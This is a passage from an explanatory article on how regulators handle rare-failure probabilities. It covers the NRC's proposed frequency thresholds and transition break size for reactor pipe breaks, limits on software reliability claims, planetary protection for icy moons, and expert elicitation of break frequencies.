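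For the first two categories, analysts must use the upper 95 percent bound on the frequency. A failure with a median estimate of one in 100,000 therefore stays in the design basis if its 95th percentile is ten times as high. This is a simple form of the committee's 1999 idea, since greater uncertainty leads to stricter treatment. For the lowest category, where the estimates are hardest to check, the committee's letter mentions only a vaguer "consideration of uncertainties".

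The choice of method can determine whether a large pipe break stays in the design basis. With the operating record alone, the bound of 1.5 in 10,000 would keep it in. But the Jeffreys prior, a standard Bayesian starting point for estimating failure rates, gives a 95th percentile of 0.96 in 10,000 from the same 20,000 reactor-years, which would put the break just outside. Crack models would give a much lower estimate.

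In practice, the separate cooling rule would still govern this break even if DG-1454 were adopted, as NRC staff told the committee in July. Another part of the proposal would relax the analysis only for breaks above a transition size. Station blackouts and failures to shut down would also stay on the list, because other regulations require plants to address them. DG-1454 would also keep some events in the design basis regardless of frequency, including any single operator action or control-system failure that could put the plant in an undesirable state.

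The staff expected the new thresholds to reclassify some other events too. Accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core would probably drop to a lower category, and failures of electrical buses could join the design basis. The definitions would be mandatory for applications submitted at least 180 days after a final rule took effect, and optional for existing plants. The staff intends that if an existing plant opts in, it must adopt the whole approach, so its owner could not accept the deletions and refuse the additions.

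One weakness is that the thresholds apply only to the frequency of the initial failure, and two equally rare failures can have very different consequences. The NRC chose this approach because estimating the frequency of whole accidents would usually take a full risk assessment, which these licensing rules do not currently require. The advisory committee supported the general approach and suggested adding limits on consequences within each category. It also had doubts about applying the proposal to new reactor designs.

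### Reactions to the proposal

The proposal was not yet a final rule in early December 2026. PolicyRisk gave August 31 as the deadline for public comments. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The NRC has finished other rules under the same executive order, including one on using results from government demonstration reactors (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*) and one on contested licensing hearings, which it published on November 3 (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

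Nieh said the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". At the committee's July meeting, Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called the thresholds reasonable and in line with precedent. He also asked how they would fit with an existing method for newer reactors, which analyzes events as rare as one in two million per year. McGuire writes that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, urged the NRC in a written comment to avoid contradictions between its overlapping rules and to keep the safeguards that protect health and the environment.

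At the same meeting, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the NRC, objected to the move away from common deterministic standards. He argued that the NRC was taking risk assessment beyond the state of the art, and that public confidence depends on uniform standards that leave little to the staff's discretion.

The proposal's wording gives some support to the point about discretion. Because the numbers are in guidance, an applicant can propose different thresholds without asking for an exemption, and the staff would judge them case by case. This should trouble a rationalist too, because the method depends on setting the acceptable risk before the analysis, and here the same applicant could supply both the estimate and the limit it has to meet.

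## The middle course: start from the estimate, then add margin

The July 2026 package has a separate rule for large pipe breaks. To set a new threshold, NRC staff started with experts' estimates of how often these breaks occur and added a margin for what the experts had left out. They kept a weaker version of the 1974 requirement for breaks above the threshold. The NRC calls this kind of regulation *risk-informed* because it uses risk estimates alongside design rules, safety margins and defense in depth.

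The new line is called the *transition break size*. A reactor's owner would analyze breaks up to that size as conservatively as today, and could analyze larger ones more realistically. The 1974 rule is section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations, and the new, optional rule would be section 50.46a.

### From a frequency to a pipe size

NRC staff worked out the cutoff break size in the early 2000s. They had no record of large breaks, so a panel of specialists estimated how often breaks of different sizes would occur as pipes and other parts of the cooling system deteriorate. Because larger breaks are rarer, the staff could choose a frequency and read the matching size from the estimates.

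They chose one in 100,000 per reactor-year. Even if every break at that frequency damaged the core, the total would be a tenth of the benchmark of one in 10,000 for core damage from all causes.

The staff also had to choose a statistic. The Commission had told them to use the mean, but they used the 95th percentile. George Apostolakis, a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reminded his colleagues of the Commission's instruction in December 2004 (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 518th Meeting*). According to the NRC's 2026 proposal, the 95th percentile gave openings 6 to 10 inches across for pressurized-water reactors and 13 to 20 inches for boiling-water reactors. In *Risk-Informed Changes to the Licensing Basis*, a 2006 lecture at MIT, Apostolakis gave the experts' ranges as 4 to 7 and 6 to 14 inches. He did not name the statistic, but he may have used the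 mean, which would give smaller sizes.

The panel had considered only the slow deterioration of parts that don't move, under normal operation and expected disturbances. The staff therefore went through other causes of a break, and other reasons to doubt the result, one at a time:

| Consideration | Staff's assessment | Did it move the line? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valves that stick open and seals that blow out | More frequent than pipe breaks, but the openings are small | No |
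| Heavy loads falling on pipes | Most heavy lifting happens with the reactor shut down, and concrete shields the pipes | No |
| Earthquakes that break a pipe directly | Would take a very large crack and a very large earthquake together | No |
| Earthquakes that break a pipe by bringing down equipment | About one in a million per year at two plants | No, but each owner must check |
| Uncertainty in the panel's estimates | Large | Yes, upward |
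| Attached pipes more prone to failure than others of similar size | Layout and operating conditions make some lines weaker | Yes, upward |

The NRC describes its margin as an allowance for all of these, but it judged each of the omitted causes too rare or too limited in size to need an allowance. It moved the threshold because of doubts about the estimates and what it knew about particular pipes.

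Bruce Bishop, a Westinghouse engineer who had served on the panel, gave the committee supporting numbers in 2004. The largest valves in his company's plants, if stuck open, would leak about as much as a broken two- to four-inch pipe. The only rare event he thought significant was water hammer, a violent pressure surge in a pipe. It might double the frequency of breaks in sound pipes, but he considered that increase smaller than the scatter in the panel's estimates.

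### The earthquake study

Accounting for earthquakes took more work. In 2008 the NRC published *Seismic Considerations for the Transition Break Size* (NUREG-1903). The researchers reviewed power plants that had been through strong earthquakes, with peak ground accelerations of 0.2 to 0.5 times gravity, and found no catastrophic failure of a large pipe. They then calculated how large a crack would have to be for a pipe to break in an earthquake expected once in 100,000 to a million years. The crack would have to extend about 30 percent of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around the pipe (40 percent of its circumference). The NRC concluded that cracks of that size were rare enough that the transition break size did not need to change.

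This conclusion depends on inspectors finding cracks before they grow that large. Robert Tregoning of the NRC staff told the committee in 2004 that researchers had also modeled the worst cracking ever found in service, at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. If an earthquake had struck while that crack was there, the pipe would have been much more likely to rupture.

The estimated frequency of breaks caused by falling equipment, one in a million per year, is a tenth of the staff's criterion, but it comes from only two plants and from estimates of ground motion published in 1994. After the Fukushima accident, US owners reassessed the earthquake hazard at every operating plant, and at some sites the results changed noticeably. The 2026 proposal would therefore require each owner to re-estimate the risk of these indirect breaks with current data.

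The NRC had another reason not to move the threshold. An earthquake strong enough to bring down the main equipment would probably also disable several emergency systems or break several pipes, so the break size assumed in the analysis would make little difference. This is a fair argument about where to set the threshold, but it is hardly reassuring about the earthquake, since the cooling would fail along with the pipe.

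### The largest attached pipe

Having decided to go above the experts' range, the staff looked for a cutoff based on the reactor's piping. In a pressurized-water reactor, the pipes attached to the 30-inch main coolant pipes are much smaller and have thinner walls. One of the largest is the surge line, usually 12 to 14 inches, which leads to the tank that controls the system's pressure. The panel thought the main pipes were much less likely to break than the attached ones, so the staff set the transition break size at the largest pipe other than the main coolant pipes.

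Boiling-water reactors have no such clear gap. For these reactors, the staff chose the larger of two lines inside the containment, the feedwater line or the line that removes heat after shutdown. These lines are typically 18 to 24 inches across, and the panel's estimated break frequencies fell sharply above about 18 to 20 inches.

Apostolakis, who had helped write the 1999 paper on structuralists and rationalists, praised this in 2004 as an excellent use of both approaches. The estimate provided a starting point, and the list of omissions provided a reason to add margin. He described the margin as four inches, the difference between the experts' 10 inches and the pipe's 14 inches.

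The real margin is smaller, because 12 and 14 inches are nominal pipe sizes and the proposal defines the line by the area inside the pipe. Surge lines have inside diameters of 10.1 to 11.2 inches, which gives them 2 to 25 percent more area than a 10-inch opening. Some plants have larger attached pipes and so a larger margin. In a boiling-water reactor whose largest relevant line is 18 inches, the transition break size would be within the experts' range of 13 to 20 inches. Most of the caution therefore comes from using the 95th percentile and the upper part of the range, rather than from the final step to a physical boundary.

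The staff also reduced the margin by counting only one end of a broken surge line. When the pipe breaks in two, water initially leaves from both ends, so they could have set the threshold at twice the pipe's area. For the largest surge lines, that equals a single opening nearly 16 inches across. The staff called the doubled area overly conservative. They used the area of one end because the experts had pictured a single round opening and because most of the loss that matters for cooling comes from the reactor side.

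The staff considered, but rejected, a smaller transition break size for the pipes that return cooler water to the reactor. Cracks should grow more slowly in those pipes, and the pipes attached to them are generally smaller. But the panel had not estimated break frequencies for individual piping systems, so the staff had no numbers to justify a smaller size.

### Breaks above the line

A full break of a 30-inch pipe, with water leaving from both ends, has at least 14 times the area of a broken surge line. Owners would still have to show that the plant could cope with such a break, but they would not have to assume a loss of outside power or a further failure.

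The required confidence would also be lower for breaks above the transition size. Up to that size, an owner who uses a realistic model must show a 95 percent probability of staying within the limits. Above it, a best estimate with no allowance for uncertainty is enough. If that estimate were only just within a limit and the model were unbiased, the chance of exceeding the limit would be roughly even.

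Owners could count on ordinary equipment only if workers could connect it by hand to the plant's own power supply within about 30 minutes of losing the grid. That would probably be too late to protect the fuel from the first effects of a large break. The NRC justifies the condition as defense in depth for managing severe accidents. Owners would also have to consider whether this equipment belongs in the plant's technical specifications, the binding conditions under which the plant may operate.

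The meaning of "cope" would also change. In the draft that Apostolakis described in 2006, the limits on temperature and oxidation would have stayed in the regulation for breaks up to the line. The 2026 version of section 50.46a moves them into guidance for all breaks. The regulation itself would require that the fuel stay coolable and that the plant keep removing heat afterward. For breaks above the line, the NRC would not accept melting, but it might accept some fuel escaping from the rods, or even some brittle rods shattering, if the owner could show that all of the fuel would still be cooled.

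In return, owners would need instruments that can detect leaks from any pipe larger than the transition break size, and would have to act on any leaks found. They would also have to inspect a sample of the welds in those pipes, chosen for their likelihood of failure, before adopting the rule and again in every inspection interval.

The panel's estimates assumed that plants would continue their traditional inspections, typically once every ten years. But current standards allow some plants to leave these welds out of their inspection samples, and industry groups are working to reduce inspections further. The NRC acknowledges that nobody knows how much more often breaks would occur if inspections were less frequent. Without the inspection requirement, owners could rely on the estimates without doing the inspections that made them plausible.

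### Limits on additional risk

The proposal limits how much risk owners may add when they use realistic analysis to justify changes to their plants. It uses the criteria in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC adopted in 1998 to judge plant changes by their effect on risk. The owner must show that any increase in risk is acceptably small, that defense in depth and adequate safety margins remain, and that monitoring would reveal equipment damage before it threatened safety.

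| Increase per reactor-year | Core damage | Large early release | Under section 50.46a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Less than 1 in 10 million | Less than 1 in 100 million | Allowed without case-by-case approval, if the NRC has approved the owner's method |
| Very small | Up to 1 in a million | Up to 1 in 10 million | Allowed with NRC approval |
| Small | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in a million | Not allowed |

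The guide permits some increases in the last row. Section 50.46a would not, because an owner could then remove all protection against breaks above the line and still pass. The core damage frequency that a change adds through these breaks is their frequency multiplied by the increase in the chance that cooling fails. By the staff's criterion, they happen at most about once in 100,000 reactor-years, so even if cooling were certain to fail, the increase would stay within a limit of one in 100,000. With a limit of one in a million, the chance that cooling fails can rise by no more than ten percentage points.

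Even the stricter limit works only if the owner's risk model uses a break frequency close to one in 100,000. If the model used one in a million, the owner could again remove all protection and still meet the limit. A separate design rule prevents this by requiring the owner to show that the plant can cope with every break, regardless of frequency, so the rule is most useful when the estimated frequency is lowest.

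The limit applies to the total effect of the changes. Otherwise an owner could make ten changes that each added slightly less than one in a million to the risk and together added almost ten times the limit. With the NRC's approval, an owner could offset an increase with an unrelated improvement, such as a more reliable electrical system. This partly satisfies rationalists because it rewards owners for reducing larger risks. The NRC would review such combinations because the total increase in risk could be small even if one change created a serious new weakness.

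Measures of core damage and large early release can miss some changes that weaken the containment, so owners would have to assess those changes under defense in depth.

These limits may not stay in place. In July 2026 the NRC asked the public whether the risk evaluation was too burdensome and whether to remove it from the rule. Without it, plants would still have to be able to cope with large breaks, but owners could use up much of a plant's margin without having to calculate the total effect on risk.

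### Two lines in the same package

The draft guide DG-1454 would end the design basis at one in 10,000 per reactor-year for most other accidents in the July package. The criterion for pipe breaks is one in 100,000, and both criteria use the 95th percentile. Suppose analysts calculate an upper bound of three in 100,000 for both an electrical fault and a class of pipe breaks. The owner could use realistic methods for the fault but would have to use conservative ones for the breaks.

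The rules also differ for the rarest failures. DG-1454 would drop most failures with an estimated frequency below one in a million from the analysis, but section 50.46a would still require an owner to analyze a complete break of the largest pipe, even if its estimated frequency were one in a trillion.

The staff chose the pipe criterion about 20 years before the executive order that prompted DG-1454, so the two thresholds have separate histories. The difference has some justification. The panel estimated only the frequency of breaks from deterioration at typical plants, so the frequency from all causes must be higher, and a stricter criterion allows for that. A criterion of one in 10,000 would also make the cutoff break size smaller, perhaps well inside the range of attached pipes that the staff considered weakest.

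But estimates for other rare failures have omissions too. If omissions justify a factor of ten for pipes, the NRC needs a reason not to apply the same factor to the control-rod accidents that DG-1454 would probably reclassify.

### Two decades of drafts

The rule has been close to completion before. In November 2006 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the NRC not issue the final draft without many significant changes. Some of these conflicted with the Commission's earlier instructions, so the staff asked the Commission what to do. Richard Dudley, who managed the project, described the answer in NRC's transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (November 2007). The Commission agreed that the rule needed more defense in depth but did not say how to provide it. It also lowered the rule's priority from high to medium.

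In August 2007 the Commission instructed the staff to allow only very small increases in risk and to look into better leak detection. The staff sent the Commission another final draft in 2010, but the NRC later discontinued the project. Both of the 2007 instructions are in the 2026 proposal, so the committee's objection had a lasting effect on the rule.

The old pipe-break rule was revived because of the crumbling fuel. Owners want to use more highly enriched uranium and keep it in the reactor longer, which makes the crumbling worse. In 2022 the Commission told the staff to address this in a rule on higher enrichment. In April 2024 it also returned a separate draft rule on brittle cladding and told the staff to consider both problems together with the pipe-break rule. Reclassifying large breaks looked faster than some of the staff's other options because the NRC already had a technical basis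 and a draft text. Several industry groups supported it.

The line has hardly changed since 2004. A later NRC review, which included new calculations and interviews with two of the original experts, supported keeping it. But the rule, which began as a way to match requirements to risk, is now also used to get a new fuel approved, so the NRC and the industry have a strong interest in where the line is set.

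NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2025), announced that November, offers another route to similar relief, based on where a pipe breaks rather than how large the break is. Under section 50.46, analysts have traditionally assumed a break without asking what could cause it. The draft guidance describes physical evidence that could persuade the staff to treat breaks at certain locations as beyond the design basis. It is mainly for designs that reduce the danger in other ways, such as fewer pipe connections, more water above the core, or cooling that needs no pumps. The guidance could matter more for new designs, because the transition break size would not apply to them automatically.

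The other route comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the industry. It proposes to use leak-before-break to show that operators of pressurized-water reactors would find a leak in a large pipe and act before the pipe broke. Owners would then not need to consider escaping fuel in large-pipe-break accidents. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), a transcript from April, records a generally favorable discussion. Robert Martin, who led the review, called this extension of leak-before-break precedent-setting and noted that owners could use it even if the new rule never passed.

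### Objections from both sides

The Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the plan in 2023, when the NRC was still asking for comments on its options. According to the NRC's summary, the group and two members of the public opposed any approach that would allow fuel to escape from the rods. Another commenter wanted the NRC to wait for more research.

The NRC replies that realistic analysis should show little or no fuel escaping, and that some escaped fuel could be harmless. A panel of specialists concluded that fairly simple calculations could bound the main consequences. But the NRC acknowledges that nobody has yet developed the models and tests for a detailed analysis, or set a limit on how much escaped fuel is acceptable. At the April meeting, committee member Thomas Roberts described a staff study in which escaped fuel could still be cooled, and said the committee's draft letter advised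 caution in applying the result to other conditions. The critics therefore have a good case that, until that research is done, owners should have to show that the fuel stays in the rods. Their case against using realistic analysis to show this is weaker.

Another objection is that the rule could undermine its own evidence. The panel assumed that plants would go on operating much as they had before, yet one of the rule's main benefits is to let owners raise power. Mario Bonaca, who chaired the 2004 meeting, called this circular. Tregoning gave the example of boiling-water reactors, where higher power had damaged steam dryers, the components that remove moisture from steam. The 2026 proposal requires owners to check that no change invalidates the transition break size, and lists higher power as a change that might. This is a sensible safeguard, but it relies on a prediction about conditions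 in which the plant has not yet operated, instead of on decades of operating experience.

Averages cause a similar problem, because the panel estimated frequencies for typical plants. In 2004 Dana Powers, another committee member, asked how the NRC would recognize a plant with unusually vulnerable pipes. Richard Barrett of the NRC staff replied that he did not know, though he expected owners of such plants to fix the problem. The proposal now requires every owner to show that the line suits the individual plant. It would also let owners propose a different line, and the NRC has asked whether that would leave similar plants with different standards.

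Rationalists have the opposite complaint, that the margin makes the estimate almost irrelevant. Apostolakis asked in 2004 why the NRC had paid for such an elaborate study if it was going to exceed the most cautious expert's answer anyway. Graham Wallis, also on the committee, thought the staff had really based the decision on the layout of the pipes and used the estimates as support. Apostolakis defended the staff, arguing that if the experts had said 10 to 18 inches, the staff would not have gone back down to 14. On that view, the estimates could have ruled out stopping at the size of the attached pipe, even though they did not determine the exact threshold.

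The committee also worried about counting the same risk twice. Stephen Rosen pointed out that the panel had already considered failures of the bolts that hold pumps and access covers together, so adding margin for them would be double counting. "When in doubt, you should double count," Apostolakis answered, to laughter. Double counting is reasonable when a few extra inches cost little, but it is harder to defend to an owner who has to pay for equipment, especially if nobody can say how much safety it adds.

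Brian Sheron, a senior NRC official, told the committee that the margin was for "things we don't know how to quantify" and that he could not tell how far above the right answer it had put the staff.

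## The case for refusing very small probabilities

Adding a margin to an estimate makes sense only if the estimate is roughly right. Some engineers think many estimates of very rare failures are too poorly supported for regulators to compare with a threshold, even with a margin added. Ladkin (2005) wrote of claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate: "Best simply to give them up."

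The argument starts from the idea that the smaller a claimed probability is, the more evidence it needs. Anyone who says that a system fails once in a billion hours should have something like a billion hours of experience with it. Nobody can collect that much experience with a new system before putting it into use, especially if it relies on complex software, so the claimed probability should not be the basis for deciding whether the system is safe enough.

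People who refuse very small probabilities object only to the lack of evidence for them. They would accept a figure of one in 1,000 if tests supported it, whereas a structuralist would keep a design rule even if the estimate were excellent.

### A billion hours of testing

Software fails when an input triggers a fault that was present from the start, not because it wears out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a program that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow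 more than ten copies.

Fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because the most frequent faults turn up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging record of one experimental program and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

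In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 1.3 years. This matters for emergency systems in nuclear plants, which rarely have to act, but it doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs per second.

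### Why prior belief does the work

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After the test, the observer's belief about λ follows the curve t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−λt), over that curve gives the chance that the program will run for another t hours:

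t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running ten more without one is 99 percent, but the chance of running another million is only 0.1 percent. The formula gives even odds when the further running time equals the failure-free time already observed. Even odds of another billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation, which is about 114,000 years. The 95 percent bound used for pipe breaks would require three billion hours.

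Real observers have opinions before a test, so Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would already have to believe to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of running for a million hours. In one example, the observer had to put the chance of a million-hour run at 45.8 percent before the test, and in another at 49.9 percent. The test raised the figure by about four percentage points at most, so nearly all of the observer's confidence came from prior belief.

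That confidence could come from the developer's record, which is usually weak evidence too. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees n projects out of n succeed, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten ultra-reliable programs in a row, there is still a one-in-12 chance that the next one falls short. For most development methods, nobody has good data on how many earlier programs were ultra-reliable.

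The argument for refusing very small probabilities is weaker for physical parts, such as coolant pipes, than for software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can build a structure to withstand more stress than it will ever meet, and infer that it will be reliable under ordinary stress. Engineers cannot make the same inference about software, because an unusual combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail. The argument still applies to pipes when the claimed probability is as low as one in a trillion.

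### Britain's ceiling on software claims

A regulator has to decide whether to allow a system even if nobody can verify a very small probability of failure. Aviation authorities kept the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour but did not apply it to software faults, for which they had manufacturers follow prescribed development practices. Littlewood and Strigini think the goal is reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years. But they object that the authorities demanded a very low probability and then accepted "some other, insufficient method" of showing it.

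British nuclear regulators limit how much a plant may rely on software. Draft guidance in 1991 barred safety analyses from assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets the same limit for any single computer-based safety system. To claim a failure probability much lower than three in ten demands, an owner must show that the developers followed rigorous standards and that an independent team examined the finished product.

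ONR also strongly recommends statistical testing, in which engineers run the system through randomly chosen, realistic emergencies. About 46,000 tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence in a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, a claim of one in a billion would take 4.6 billion tests.

Under this ceiling, a manufacturer gains nothing by calculating a failure probability of one in ten million, because the plant gets credit for only one in 10,000. Any further protection has to come from a separate system. At Britain's Sizewell B plant, the overall protection had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. To meet that target, the designers claimed one in 1,000 for the primary system and one in 10,000 for a secondary system built from simple hardware. ONR still expects a simple hardware backup in such cases, although it will consider two different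 computer-based systems if the owner makes a special case for them.

Eleven regulators and technical organizations from nine countries, including ONR, take a similar position in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). They treat claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 with "extreme caution". They also forbid owners to reach that figure by combining four systems that each fail one time in ten. They consider their positions applicable to AI in nuclear plants.

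ONR says that better software engineering could one day justify a figure below the British limit. In particular circumstances, it already lets owners use a lower best estimate in a plant's probabilistic risk assessment, so a number that ONR would reject when judging the system itself can still reduce the estimated risk of the whole plant.

### Microbes on icy moons

Space agencies face the same problem when they send spacecraft to moons that may have oceans under the ice. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. COSPAR, the international scientific committee that sets the contamination guidelines, adopted a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that a mission puts a living microbe into the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. The figure dates from 1964, and the historical literature does not record the reason for it.

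Mission planners used the *Coleman-Sagan formula* to check compliance. They multiplied the number of microbes on the spacecraft by the fractions expected to survive cleaning, the voyage and the radiation near Jupiter, then by the chances of reaching the ocean and growing there. An example calculation in 2000 gave 3.8 in 100,000, which was below the limit.

The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) advised NASA to stop using the formula. Its chapter *Binary Decision Trees* explains that scientists could not estimate most of the factors even to within a few powers of ten. Standard tests count only microbes that grow in the laboratory, but biologists have grown fewer than 1 percent of the kinds of single-celled organisms found in nature. If the example from 2000 had understated the number of microbes a thousandfold, the true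 result would have been nearly 400 times the limit.

The factors also overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the voyage and the radiation near Jupiter would each kill 999 microbes in 1,000. Multiplying the two survival rates gives one survivor in a million. But the microbes that survive the voyage are probably the ones that resist radiation, so the true figure could be close to one in 1,000.

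The committee proposed a decision tree of seven yes-or-no questions instead:

1. Does the destination lack liquid water?
2. Does it lack any chemical element that life from Earth needs?
3. Are its physical conditions too extreme for any known life from Earth?
4. Does it lack an accessible source of chemical energy?
5. Is the chance that the spacecraft will touch a habitable environment within 1,000 years below one in 10,000?
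6. Are complex organic nutrients too scarce for damaged microbes to survive?
7. Would five hours at 60°C kill every type of microbe that could multiply there?

A single "yes" would exempt the mission from strict sterilization. Planners would still clean the spacecraft and, if the exemption relied on the last question, carry out the mild heating. If every answer was "no", they would have to heat the whole spacecraft above 110°C for 30 hours, or possibly cancel the mission.

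NASA kept the numerical limit. Engineers at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a full probabilistic risk assessment for Europa Clipper, launched in October 2024 (*Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary*, 2024). An important part of their case was that geological activity would carry debris from the surface into the ocean very slowly, which lowered the estimated probability by a factor of 100 to 100,000. In the engineers' favor, the 2012 committee had considered the geology the easiest part to estimate.

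COSPAR has also kept probabilities. It restructured its policy in 2024, and NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024) lists a less prescriptive approach among the aims. According to COSPAR (2026), the policy for icy worlds now combines a probability-based assessment with a lower temperature limit for life. COSPAR prefers temperature to the presence of liquid water as a criterion because some brines stay liquid below −40°C but are uninhabitable. The temperature limit resembles the committee's questions about physical conditions, but planners use it as an input to the probability calculation.

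Some of the rules avoid probabilities. *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) recommends restricting every sample brought back from an icy world. Olsson-Francis, Sephton and colleagues write that the guidelines for Mars added limits on the number of microbes and spores after the Viking missions, when scientists concluded that the planet was less hospitable than they had thought. Engineers can estimate a spore count by sampling the spacecraft before launch.

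### Reliability from long service

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that airliners became very reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, flew them for a very long time, and learned from the accidents. Regulators demand extremely low failure rates, which makes airliners an apparent counterexample to refusing very small probabilities, but Downer argues that calculation contributed little to their reliability. Tests and models always depend on assumptions about how well they represent real flight, and nobody can check those assumptions closely enough to establish a rate of one in a billion in advance.

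If so, regulators cannot expect the same result from a technology that has the calculations but lacks the operating history. Downer applies this argument to nuclear reactors, which are few and vary in design. The industry cannot learn about rare failures by experiencing many of them, because even one could be catastrophic.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar route to reliability in 1993. A product can become extremely reliable if each new version changes little and runs long enough to build up a record. They warned that this works only if engineers understand how the parts interact. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to a weaker one, and in some large programs new fixes eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

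Even in aviation, it takes a long time to confirm a very low failure rate from service experience. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 67 years to reach a billion hours. Downer's argument explains why people can trust mature designs, but it is little help to a regulator assessing the first version of a design.

### The judgment that remains

A regulator who rejects a probability estimate must still decide whether the system is safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that some people had used their earlier argument to defend certifying aviation software without probabilities. Other engineers also rejected probabilities but wanted stricter development practices. Littlewood and Strigini replied that deciding which practices are better requires asking which are more likely to prevent accidents,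 and that this is a question about probability.

The decision tree has the same difficulty. Its fifth question contains the old threshold of one in 10,000, and the others don't specify how sure the scientists must be. The committee was right that the tree avoids multiplying bad estimates, but one mistaken "yes" is enough to exempt a mission. If scientists are 99 percent sure that a moon has no liquid water and answer "yes", the chance that they have wrongly exempted the mission is 1 percent, or 100 times the limit, although a wrong exemption would not always lead to contamination.

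Littlewood and Strigini also denied proposing a universal limit such as one in 10,000. They called it "absurd" to apply the same limits to every system, because some protection systems need only a few lines of code while air traffic control runs on vast networks. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests practical, so the main doubt may now be whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test software recognizes every failure.

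Refusing very small probabilities in every case can also reduce safety. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

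The alternative is to quantify the doubt as well. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgment to remain part of any safety case for software, and favor treating the experts' confidence formally. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. If an analyst pessimistically assumes that the system fails every time if the expert is wrong, the overall probability of failure is about one in 100. This gives the regulator a more cautious figure than the British ceiling, and the expert can see that improving it requires better evidence rather than a lower estimate.

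Designers may still need more reliability than anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than Sizewell B's. They wrote that in such cases society can accept the system with limited confidence, do without it, or set a looser requirement at first and openly accept the additional risk.

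## How accurate are expert estimates of rare failures?

The specialists behind the US pipe-break rule had to estimate the frequency of an event that had never happened. NRC staff turned to them because the staff did not trust either operating records or computer models on their own. A new kind of cracking can grow for years before it appears in operating records. Computer models can project future failures, but according to NRC's *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development*, a 2004 staff summary, it was not uncommon for their estimates to vary by a factor of 100,000 or more.

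### How the panel worked

NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Robert Tregoning, Lee Abramson and Paul Scott, 2008) gives the full account. NRC staff began with 55 names, approached 25 people and chose 12, all with at least 25 years of relevant experience. Four worked mainly as NRC consultants, three represented reactor makers and owners, three did research for the industry, and two came from the European regulatory community.

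Not all the experts answered every question. Tregoning told the reactor-safety advisers in November 2004 that nine had given estimates for pressurized-water reactors and eight for boiling-water reactors (NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices Subcommittee* (2004)).

At their first meeting, in February 2003, the panelists separated pipes from other components, such as the reactor vessel, pumps and valves, and then went through the pipes system by system. For each system they listed what could affect the chance of a break: its dimensions, materials and loads, how it could age, and how owners inspect and maintain it. They also defined six break sizes and three plant ages (25, 40 and 60 years).

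Four panelists then worked out *base cases*, which are break frequencies for a few pipes under precisely specified conditions. Two started from operating records and two from fracture models. Their answers differed widely even for the same pipe, so the panel spent most of a second meeting discussing why. Each panelist could then start from the base case that seemed most realistic or develop another starting point.

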